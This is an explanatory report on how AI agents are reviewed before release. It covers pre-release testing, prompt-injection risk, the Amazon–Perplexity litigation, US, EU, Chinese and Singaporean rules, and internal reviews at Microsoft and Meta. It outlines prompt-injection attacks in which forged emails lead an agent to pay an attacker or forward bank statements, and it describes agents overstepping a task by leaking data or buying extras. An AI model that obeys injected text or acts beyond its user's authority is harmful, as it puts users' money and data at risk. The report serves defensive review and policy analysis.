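# How AI agents are reviewed for legal and safety risks before release, by large companies, independent developers and open-source projects

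## What an AI agent is, who builds one, and what there is to review

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools that change things outside the conversation. A chatbot asked about an electricity bill replies with text, while an agent with access to a mailbox and a browser can find the bill, open the supplier's website and pay it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used agents, notes that chatbots often cause harm when a person acts on their output, while an agent can cause it directly. This makes pre-release review especially important. Such review includes any check, formal or informal, that a developer makes before offering an agent to users.

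There is no settled definition of exactly what counts as an AI agent. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) lists only common features in its guidance for businesses that deploy agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026): some independent planning, decision-making and action over multiple steps towards a user's goal. Staufer and colleagues needed a more precise definition for their catalogue, so they included a system only if it could work with little oversight, reliably make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions, write to a computer as well as read from it, and adapt to new tasks. *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of developers at IBM, requires only a foundation model, access to tools, and the autonomy to choose and carry out a series of actions. An agent that only pays bills could empty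 a bank account, but the catalogue would exclude it because it can't adapt to new tasks, while the IBM study would count it as an agent.

### The model and the scaffold

The model takes in text and produces text. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that a model on its own has no memory between calls and cannot run a tool, only produce a request to run one. The scaffold is the software around the model (tools, memory, permissions, instructions) that turns it into an agent.

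The two work in a loop. The scaffold sends the model its standing instructions, the user's request and a list of available tools. The model returns a tool request, such as a search of the mailbox for "electricity". The scaffold runs the search if the permissions allow it, adds the results to the text so far, and calls the model again. The loop repeats until the task ends or the scaffold stops it.

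Engineers use "scaffolding" and "harness" in different ways. Hugging Face reserves "scaffolding" for what the model works from, such as its instructions and tool descriptions, and "harness" for the loop that runs the model, but notes that many developers use "harness" for everything except the model. "Scaffold" in the broad sense covers both of Hugging Face's categories.

### One bill, step by step

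Suppose a user types, "Pay the electricity bill that came this morning." The scaffold gives the model access to mail search, a browser logged in to the user's accounts, and a saved bank card.

The agent searches the mailbox and finds two matching messages, the new bill and a reminder about a bill the user paid last week. If the agent picks the reminder, it has taken a mistaken action, with no attacker involved. The agent can make a similar mistake at the end of the task if the connection drops after the payment goes through but before the confirmation page loads. The scaffold then restarts the task, and the agent pays again.

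Anyone who knows the mailbox's address can also send it a message. Prompt injection is text placed in a web page, file or message that an agent reads and wrongly treats as an instruction. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes a user who asks an agent to deal with overnight email, which includes a malicious message that causes the agent to find the user's bank statements and send them to the attacker. In the bill example, a forged message might claim that the supplier has new payment details.

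David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), traces the weakness to the way language models work. A model receives the user's request and a stranger's email as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, and nothing inside it enforces a boundary between the two. Databases can keep commands apart from stored data, which gives programmers a reliable fix for SQL injection, an older attack in which a hostile entry in a web form runs as a database command. David C thinks prompt injection may never be completely fixed. Filtering out suspicious phrases is a poor substitute, since an attacker can reword a message endlessly or write one that contains no such phrases, such as a polite note about new bank details. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes the most effective real attacks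 as increasingly like social engineering, the manipulation that con artists practise on people.

Next the agent opens the supplier's website, which may have terms that forbid automated visitors or require them to identify themselves. In one ongoing dispute, Amazon sued Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser, alleging that Comet's assistant breached Amazon's terms by shopping inside users' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent. A district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction in March 2026, reasoning that the assistant needed Amazon's permission as well as the users', according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The appeals court vacated the injunction in August. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that the court held, on the facts before it, that the user and not the tool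 "accesses" the site under the federal computer-fraud statute. The court left its ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The ruling interprets only that statute. Whether a customer who sends an agent has broken a website's terms is a separate question of contract, and the website may close the customer's account in the meantime.

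The agent then reaches the payment form. The supplier needs an account number and a postcode, but the form also has optional boxes for a date of birth and a second phone number, both of which are in the emails the agent has just read. If the agent fills in those boxes, it leaks data that the task did not require. This leak, too, can happen without an attacker, though an injected instruction could cause a much larger one.

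Last, the checkout page has a pre-ticked box for a year of boiler cover. The agent leaves it ticked and presses "pay", which settles the bill but also buys the user a service contract they did not want. IMDA treats reversibility as one of the main factors in how much harm a fault can do, and singles out actions that create obligations to others, such as a contract or a sale, as hard to undo.

Developers commonly use sandboxes and approval prompts to limit this kind of damage. A sandbox is an environment that restricts what an agent's actions can reach. It could confine the browser to the supplier's site and keep it away from the user's other files, but it cannot contain the whole task, because the payment has to reach a real company. An approval prompt is a request for the user to confirm an action before the agent takes it. OpenAI says its ChatGPT agent pauses for confirmation before steps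 such as completing a purchase.

An approval prompt protects the user only against problems the user can spot. "Pay £84.20 to your electricity supplier?" looks correct even when the account details came from the forged email. The prompt also comes too late to protect the date of birth if the form sent each entry as the agent typed it. People who see many prompts tend to approve them without reading, so IMDA recommends keeping requests short, making the risk clear, and regularly auditing how people respond.

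### Why a safety test of the model does not clear the agent

A safety test of a model gives it prompts and grades the responses. For the bill-paying agent, such a test could estimate how readily the model follows an instruction hidden in an email. This estimate is useful because a more resistant model helps every agent built on it. But most of what went wrong above depended on things the model's developer never saw. The scaffold's author gave the agent a saved card with no spending limit and wrote the restart routine that paid twice. The supplier wrote the website's terms.

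Two agents that use the same model can carry different risks. Suppose one can read messages only from a supplier's address, can pay only payees the user has already saved, and asks before every payment. The other can read the whole mailbox and has an unrestricted card. If the model obeys a forged email, the saved-payee rule blocks the payment in the first agent, but the second sends money to a thief. Testing the model alone would not reveal this difference. Liu (2026) therefore argues in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a United Nations University report, that evaluation should cover the whole system: the model together with its tools, memory, permissions, control loop and recovery procedures.

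An agent's permissions and connected tools can make it unsafe even when the model behaves as its developer intended. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber-security agencies in five countries, describes a scenario in which a business gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker later breaks into a minor tool connected to the agent and inherits the agent's access, then alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because every action appears to come from a trusted agent.

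A test of the whole agent also goes out of date, because a new model version, an extra tool or a changed instruction produces a different system. IMDA advises organisations to review the agent again when such changes occur.

### Who builds agents

Reviewing the whole system is harder to organise than reviewing a model, because often no single party has all the components. Five kinds of developer build agents.

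Companies that train frontier models, the most capable general models, also sell their own agents, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Anthropic's Claude Code. Many more companies build products on models they do not train. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues catalogued run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

Platforms such as Microsoft's Copilot Studio let customers assemble agents from ready-made parts, often without programming. The customer supplies the instructions and connects the accounts, so the customer may be the only one who knows what the finished agent can access. The customer is also usually the deployer, the business or person who puts an agent to use.

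Independent developers are people or small teams who start, build and distribute their own products outside a company. *Focused on the User, Overlooking the Risks* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is an interview study of such developers in China. It distinguishes them from freelancers, who build what a client orders, and from corporate teams, which divide the work among specialised roles and have institutional safeguards. Its examples of what independent developers build include an agent that polishes résumés and an AI companion. These developers often promote their agents on social media and share them by direct link, so the agents reach the public without going through an app store.

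An open-source project publishes code that anyone may read, change and run. OpenClaw, a personal assistant that people control through chat services such as Telegram and Slack, is a prominent example. Open-source contributors typically organise their work on public code-hosting sites, and Zhang and colleagues use this to distinguish them from independent developers.

| Developer | Who controls the model | Who controls the scaffold | How users get the agent |
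|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier company | The company | The company | The company's own app or service |
| Company building on another's model | The model's supplier | The company | The company's own app or service |
| Platform | The platform or its supplier | Platform and customer share it | The customer deploys it, usually on the platform |
| Independent developer | Usually a supplier | The developer, sometimes within a platform's limits | Direct links, social media or a platform |
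| Open-source project | Often whoever runs the code | The project, then anyone who changes a copy | Anyone can download it |

The categories overlap. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, publishes the code of its browser agent Agent TARS, so an "open source" agent can be a large company's product or a volunteer's. An independent developer may build on a platform or publish source code. A company that builds an agent for its own staff is both developer and deployer. A user can therefore infer little from an agent's category about how much review to expect. It is more useful to know what funding and staff the agent has, and whether anyone can withdraw it.

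### The checks, in order

A full review would go through design, legal review, testing, limited release and general release, though the developer may have to start over if a problem comes up at any stage.

Design comes first because it determines what the agent can do. IMDA advises giving an agent only the tools and data its task needs, and enforcing those limits in software instead of relying on the model to follow them. David C relays a rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to what that party would have. An agent reading a stranger's email would then be unable to use the user's bank card until the user stepped in. Such decisions need time and knowledge more than money, and one person can make them. They also make the agent less convenient, because it can do less.

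Legal review checks whether the agent is permitted to do what its design enables it to do. For the bill-paying agent, that means reading the terms of the websites it visits, the data-protection and payment rules that apply, and the contract with the model's supplier, including who bears which losses. A developer can read terms of service without help, but judging an unsettled question, such as the one between Amazon and Perplexity, takes a lawyer, which means paying for one or having one on staff.

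Testers run the whole task, ideally on a dummy supplier's website with no real money behind it. They check whether the agent paid the bill, chose the right tool, gave it the right input and asked for approval when it should have. Testing also includes red-teaming, a deliberate attempt to make the system fail or misbehave. Because the same request can lead to different actions on different runs, IMDA recommends repeating tests many times and under varied conditions. Testing fifty versions of the bill task twenty times each takes a thousand complete runs, each with many calls to a model that the developer may be renting. Someone also has to build the dummy site and examine the failures. An independent developer can try a handful of cases by hand for almost nothing, but that will seldom reveal a fault that appears once in five hundred runs.

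In a limited release, a small group uses the agent before everyone else does. A limited release that widens in steps, with a decision at each step to continue, hold or withdraw, is called a staged rollout. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, first gave coding agents only to its own employees, for use on lower-risk systems and without connections to outside tool servers. It planned to extend them later to other agencies and then to contractors. A limited release requires staff to watch the logs and, above all, control over distribution. A company that runs an agent on its own servers can limit access to a thousand users, but an open-source project cannot stop anyone from downloading a version it has labelled "experimental".

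Someone must accept the remaining risk before an agent is generally released, and in a one-person project that person also wrote the code. After release, the operator of a hosted agent can switch it off or repair it for every user at once, while a developer who publishes downloadable code can release a corrected version but has to rely on people to install it.

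## Which developers the law requires to review an agent before release

Few laws require developers to review AI agents specifically. Whether the US state laws apply depends on how much computing power went into the model and how much its developer earns. The European Union's rules depend mainly on a system's purpose, and China's on whether the public can use it. As a result, one developer may have to do several kinds of review for a simple agent even though another doesn't have to review an agent that can access someone else's bank account.

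### Three American state laws

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing one regulatory template, and much of their wording is identical.

All three define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model). Anyone who trains such a model is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer", and most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers.

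The statute reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to publish and follow a safety framework, a written policy on which risks the company tests for and what results would stop a release. The framework must describe how the company sets its risk thresholds, uses outside evaluators and reviews its assessments when deciding whether to release. The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The summary can appear in a system card, a developer's published report on how it tested a model or agent and what it found. A frontier developer below the revenue line must publish only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them.

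The company chooses the thresholds itself, and no official approves the release. Once the company publishes the framework, however, failing to comply with it is a violation. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* describes an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act that would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model it had itself judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final text, in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), contains no such prohibition.

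Governor Kathy Hochul had objected that New York's RAISE Act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed in March 2026 brought the act close to California's law. They also cut the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

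| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| Report when a new model comes out | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027 |
| Registration with the state | None | From January 2027, renewed every two years | From January 2027, renewed every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
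| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The main new requirement in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is a yearly audit. The auditor and the company may have no financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the framework and disclosure rules, and the company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The audit checks procedure and need not coincide with a release, and the Act does not require the auditor to test a model.

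The penalties are small for companies of this size. The maximum for a first violation is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that qualifies as large. The main penalty clauses apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company that trained a frontier model and never published its report would break the law without facing those penalties. New York has begun to set up enforcement. The state has opened registration, and its attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

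Even for the companies they cover, these laws barely address an agent's ordinary failures. The risk assessments concern catastrophes, which the statutes define as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a model escaping control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Theft counts as such a crime, so the definition includes some actions by agents, but emptying one user's bank account would fall far below the damage threshold. The definition also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute, which seems to exclude a bill paid twice because of a faulty restart routine.

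The statutes require a report when a developer releases a new or substantially modified *model*. A laboratory that gives an already released model a browser and a saved bank card has built a new agent with new risks, but the wording of the statutes probably does not require a new report.

These laws do not cover most developers of agents. A company that rents access to GPT or Claude has not trained a frontier model, whatever its revenue. The position of a company that fine-tunes a model is less clear, because the computing total includes the original training run. California and New York address this by defining a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power. The Illinois definition is looser, but the revenue test would still exempt a start-up from the heavier duties and the civil penalties.

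Congress could displace all three laws. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026) explains that President Trump's executive order of December 2025 did not itself override any state law. The order did lead to a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a bipartisan House proposal that would have allowed federal preemption of state AI laws for that period. After the November 2026 midterm elections gave Democrats both chambers, Smith expected the patchwork of state laws to continue but thought a federal standard possible (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

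### The European Union

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) has no revenue threshold. It applies to deployers and to any provider, wherever based, that develops an AI system or model and puts it on the EU market. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). It postponed only certain duties and kept the general application date of 2 August 2026, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026).

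Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the EU AI Act since August 2025. Article 53 requires them to document the model, give information to the businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 also requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including by red-teaming, and to assess and reduce the risks. The act presumes systemic risk when a model's training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can fine a model provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €300 million, far more than the American penalties.

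A company that builds on someone else's model does not normally take on these duties. Under 2025 Commission guidelines, a company that modifies a model counts as a new provider only if the modification used more than about a third of the original training compute, a threshold few agent developers will come near.

The rules on high-risk uses matter more to them, because these rules depend on an agent's purpose. The listed fields include employment, education, migration and access to essential services. An agent that sorts job applications for an employer is high-risk even if one person built it, but one that polishes an applicant's own résumé probably is not. Before release, the provider of a high-risk system must set up risk management, test the system, write technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. The provider must then complete a conformity assessment,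 which is a formal check against the act's requirements. For most of the listed uses, the provider carries out this check itself.

These duties were due to start in August 2026. The Omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Fines for violations can reach €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher for a large company or lower for a small one.

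A deployer can also become a provider without writing any code. Article 25 assigns the provider's duties to anyone who repurposes a general system for a high-risk use. An employer that builds a recruitment agent on a no-code platform could therefore have to carry out the full set of checks.

Article 50's transparency duties apply more broadly. Since August 2026, providers of systems that interact with people have had to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Providers must also mark synthetic text, images and audio. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. Meeting both rules does not ensure that an agent carries out its tasks correctly.

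The act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, except from its rules on prohibited practices, high-risk uses and transparency. An open-source agent that writes to strangers for its user would therefore probably still have to disclose that it is AI. Open-source *models* are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. According to the act's preamble, developers who charge for open-source components, or make money from them through paid support, should not benefit from the exemption.

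The EU Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) comes closer to a general duty to review software before release. It covers commercially supplied "products with digital elements", which would include an agent that users install on a computer or phone, along with any remote service the product needs to work. It generally excludes services used only through a browser. The manufacturer, whether a company or an individual, must assess the product's cybersecurity risks, release it without known exploitable vulnerabilities, document all this and provide security updates. For most products, the manufacturer can do the conformity assessment itself.

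Under the regulation as adopted in 2024, these duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026. Breaching the central requirements can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. David C suspects that prompt injection has no complete fix, and if so, it is unclear how the rule on known vulnerabilities will apply to it. A developer who cannot remove the weakness could still restrict the agent's permissions, and the act ties its security requirements to the manufacturer's own risk assessment.

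The act does not cover free software supplied outside commercial activity. It sets lighter rules for "open-source software stewards", organisations such as foundations that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use. A steward must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities and report some vulnerabilities and incidents, but cannot receive an administrative fine. Only a legal entity can be a steward, so an individual volunteer cannot be one.

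### China's filing rules and official guidance on agents

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to providers of any size that serve the public in mainland China. Under Article 17, a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, providers of public chatbots have filed before launch. A developer whose app calls a model that another provider has already filed completes a simpler registration with the local internet regulator. The authorities can order a provider to correct violations or suspend the service, and other laws provide for fines.

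The assessment mainly covers content. TC260-003, a technical document issued in 2024 to guide it, calls for human reviewers to sample at least 1,000 answers to test questions, of which at least 90% must be acceptable. Such a test might catch a chatbot that produces banned political material, but it would reveal almost nothing about whether an agent asks permission before spending money.

On 8 May 2026, three Chinese government bodies, including the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued guidelines on agents (Xinhua, *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents*, 2026). Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) describes this as the first time Chinese policy has treated agents as a subject of their own and not just as applications of language models. The guidelines sort agents by sector, with mandatory standards, government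 filing and product recalls for healthcare and public safety, and self-regulation for low-risk sectors, according to City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*. Although that title calls them regulations, the guidelines are "implementation opinions", a form that usually announces policy for agencies to turn into binding rules later, so it is safer to read them as a plan than as duties developers already have.

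Singapore's guidance is more practical. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) calls the framework that IMDA published in January 2026 the first in the world specifically for AI agents. The framework recommends that organisations limit an agent's risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls and help users act responsibly. It covers agents that organisations buy as well as those they build. Compliance is voluntary, but an organisation remains legally accountable for what its agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* (2026) notes. The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies is also advisory, so the official documents that cover agents' permissions in most detail are largely non-binding.

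### Four developers compared

Suppose four developers each release an agent that reads email and pays bills. The first is a frontier laboratory with more than $500 million in revenue. The second is a 20-person start-up that pays to use the laboratory's model. The third is a student who sells the agent through a chat group. The fourth is a group of volunteers who publish their agent on the code-hosting site GitHub and earn nothing from it.

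| Developer | American state laws | European Union | China, if it offers a service there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier laboratory | Framework and model report; registration and audit in some states | Model evaluation, transparency, cybersecurity review of installable products | Security assessment and filing |
| 20-person start-up | None of the three | Transparency; cybersecurity review if users install the agent | Probably registration, if the underlying model is already on file |
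| Student | None of the three | Same as the start-up | Probably the same as the start-up |
| Volunteer project | None of the three | Transparency may apply; no cybersecurity review if non-commercial | Unclear for code alone; a hosted public service may need to register |

The laboratory has by far the most legal duties, but most of them concern the model. If it releases the bill-paying agent six months after the model, the law may require little further review of the agent itself. Any testing it does of payment limits or approval prompts will be mostly voluntary.

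A small change to the start-up's product can affect which laws apply more than growth does. Moving from a website to a desktop app could bring the agent under the Cyber Resilience Act, and adding a feature that ranks job candidates would make it high-risk under the AI Act. EU data-protection law may also require an impact assessment before the agent starts reading mailboxes, if the processing is likely to put people at high risk. In the United States, the three frontier laws would not apply to the start-up, however large it grew, as long as it never trained a frontier model.

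EU law treats someone who sells an installable agent as a manufacturer, with much the same basic obligations as a software company. A student who sells one through a private chat group may well not know these obligations exist, and may never come to a regulator's attention, because few authorities seem likely to look for sales there.

The law requires the least of the volunteers, although their agent may have the most users. That changes if they start charging for the agent. If a company builds the code into a paid product, the company becomes the manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act and must check the components it has taken from others. People who download the code directly from GitHub don't get that check. Neither the New York nor the Illinois act gives any of these users a right to sue, and whether they could recover money after a bad payment depends on contract and product liability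 law.

### Whether size is the right test

California's legislature explained in SB 53 that it chose the thresholds because it wanted to track serious risks from the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier." A laboratory can assign a team to write a framework and answer auditors, but the same work might take up much of a 20-person company's year. The catastrophes in the statute also depend heavily on the model's abilities. If only the most capable models can give expert help with a biological weapon, it makes sense to examine those models rather than other software. Reviewing them also benefits the many agents built on them.

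Tests based on a developer's size are also convenient for regulators. A company knows its revenue and can estimate how much computing power it will use before training begins. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply early and that outsiders can verify. A test based on what an agent can do would be much harder to apply, because a user can change that by, for example, connecting a bank account.

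The argument against these thresholds is that an agent's power to do damage comes largely from its permissions. A one-person business's agent that can send payments without approval is more dangerous to its user than a laboratory's agent that can only search the web. The thresholds may also become outdated quickly as cheaper models improve. The legislature acknowledged this in SB 53, finding that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risk in future and that new legislation may then be necessary. The Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but its task is to keep them focused on frontier models and well-resourced developers.

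These arguments partly concern different harms. A threshold based on computing power is a reasonable first filter for mass-casualty weapons and models that escape control, and the objection about permissions is weaker there. The objection seems right for stolen savings and leaked mailboxes, which the state laws are not designed to prevent. Extending the laws' full requirements to every small developer would be a poor remedy, since a framework for catastrophic risk would not make a student's payment agent ask for confirmation.

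A narrower rule could require a spending limit, a confirmation step and a basic prompt-injection test for any commercial agent that can spend money or send messages. A small developer could comply with a few days' work and without an auditor. Enforcement would still be weak for agents shared by direct link. The closest existing law is the Cyber Resilience Act, which applies to commercial software regardless of the developer's size. But it is about security, so it suits attacks such as a forged email better than errors such as paying the same bill twice.

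## Legal review inside a large company

The law leaves most of an agent's review to its developer, so what a large company checks before launch depends largely on its own clearance process. A product team describes the feature, and specialists in privacy, security and law approve it, ask for changes or pass it to someone more senior.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes the company's own review process in detail. Customers can check some of its claims, such as that an agent asks for approval before sending an email, but they have to trust Microsoft on others, such as that its reviews have become more rigorous.

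### From intake form to launch

Suppose a Microsoft team wants to add bill payment to an email assistant. The team would first answer a few factual questions. Software would then assign the feature a risk level and send the team the matching requirements. Microsoft says this helps employees who are not experts in AI risk, and that it has added quality checks. But an accurate risk level still depends on complete answers. If the team writes that the feature "helps users manage bills" and doesn't mention that it uses a saved bank card, the software may treat it as low-risk.

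Microsoft employees submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI cases between July 2025 and June 2026, about ten every working day. In the same period, the company's "Sensitive Uses" programme took more than 450 cases, roughly a quarter of all it has handled since 2019. More than 30% of these involved agents or similar kinds of autonomy.

Microsoft counts a case as a Sensitive Use if foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. An agent paying the wrong electricity bill doesn't clearly meet any of these criteria, but Microsoft seems to apply them broadly to agents. Copilot Cowork, which sends emails and schedules meetings for office workers, qualified because of its agentic capabilities. A feature that lets Microsoft 365 Copilot remember users between conversations also went through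 Sensitive Uses review, according to Microsoft's *Principles and approach*.

A privacy reviewer traces the data an agent handles. For bill payment, the reviewer lists what the agent copies from the mailbox, which servers receive it, how long each server keeps it and whether the model's supplier may reuse it. If the model receives a picture of the whole screen, the reviewer might require the team to crop it or hide fields the task does not need.

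Security specialists look for ways to attack or misuse the feature, an exercise known as threat modelling. Microsoft has added methods to address threats specific to agents, including misused tools, agents that gain extra permissions, false information planted in an agent's memory and interference between agents. Its security rules also cover access control, logging and reliable shutdown. More than 3,000 engineers attended workshops on the new methods, though it is hard to tell from attendance how many faults they went on to find.

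Lawyers read the relevant contracts and statutes and advise on whatever remains uncertain. Outsiders rarely see this advice, because legal privilege generally lets a company keep it confidential, even in court. Public accounts of how companies approve launches therefore contain much more about security and ethics reviews than about legal advice.

Difficult cases go up the hierarchy. At Microsoft, staff called responsible AI champions help product groups day to day and work with division-level leaders. A Responsible AI Council of corporate vice presidents, led by the company's president and its chief technology officer, holds quarterly oversight meetings, so it can set policy but can hardly decide on each feature. A separate programme advises teams on new capabilities, such as agents that operate a computer, before formal rules exist. IBM describes a similar hierarchy, in which "focal points"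 in each business unit assess ordinary cases and forward harder ones to its AI Ethics Board.

Reviewers can attach conditions to a launch. For Cowork, they identified prompt injection, harmful content and unreliable work as key risks. The product team then limited Cowork to its user's existing permissions and made it flag suspected injections and label its output as AI-assisted. Cowork also refuses to evaluate individual employees' performance. Microsoft reports that tests showed "a higher degree of resistance" to the risks, but the case study includes no score or baseline, so customers can't verify the result from it.

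It is also hard to tell how often review stops a release. Microsoft reports how many cases were submitted to its release reviews, but not how many it refused or delayed. A filing under the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes Microsoft's commitment to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce. That commitment is part of its policy on frontier models, and most agent features raise more ordinary risks.

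Clearance ends with a record of what the reviewers approved and on what conditions. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes an internal tool that brings the requirements together to support this documentation. The agent's actions also need to be recorded, and that logging can fail. Outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the Microsoft 365 audit log. Microsoft had captured the activity elsewhere. It searched more than 90 million security logs, found no evidence of harm to customers and fixed the fault. If an agent paid a bill twice, a gap like this could leave the user unable to show that the agent made the second payment.

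### Meta's automated reviews

In May 2025, NPR reported from internal documents that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Product teams would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision listing the risks and the requirements to meet before launch. Previously, human reviewers had to approve most changes. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep people for new and complex issues. But according to the documents, it was also considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

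Some automation makes sense for a company with thousands of launches, since a change to a button's colour does not need a lawyer. With agents, it is hard to recognise which cases are new. On a questionnaire written for older products, a team could truthfully answer that its agent does not share data with other companies, even if the agent would forward bank statements when a stranger emailed it instructions to do so. The team also has a deadline, which gives it a reason to see its own feature as low-risk. Meta said it audits the automated decisions, which could catch such mistakes if people check enough of the approved features before launch. The 90% figure describes how much work Meta wanted to automate and does not measure how many risks the software misses.

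### Legal questions that agents raise

A lawyer reviewing an agent asks many of the same questions as for any other software, but the agent's ability to act on someone's behalf raises several more.

One question in legal review is whether the agent can accept a contract for its user. In the United States it generally can. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, allows automated programs to form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions. If an agent leaves a pre-ticked box for boiler cover ticked, its user may therefore have bought the cover, although other laws may allow them to cancel. A reviewer could require the agent to untick optional extras and show the user everything in the basket before it pays.

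The team must also decide which actions need the user's consent. Cowork asks before any action that sends or modifies content, unless the user already gave permission in the original instructions. This exception saves users from approving the same thing twice, but it requires a judgment about what the instructions covered. An agent told to "pay the electricity bill that came this morning" might take that as permission to pay a bank account that first appeared in that morning's email, although the user authorised only a payment to the supplier. It would be sensible to require the agent to ask again whenever the payee is new or the amount is unusual.

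A company needs to describe accurately what data its agent sends from the user's computer. In his opinion for the federal appeals court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) described what happens when a user asks the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser to find something on Amazon. The assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions. Perplexity has said that Comet stores login details only on the user's device, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2025). Both statements can be true, but a user who reads only the second may not realise that a picture of their account page goes to Perplexity. Legal review might lead to a clearer notice, or to software that blanks out addresses and past orders before it sends the picture.

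A company's marketing has to match both the product and the company's other statements about it. In its lawsuit over Comet, Amazon alleged that a Perplexity executive had denied that the browser was "agentic", contradicting the company's marketing, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Amazon later quoted Perplexity's description of an assistant that "behaves like an efficient human shopper" as evidence that it acted autonomously. Marketing claims can also create work for engineers. If a company advertises that its bill-paying agent never pays without asking, engineers have to make sure this holds even when the agent restarts after a dropped connection.

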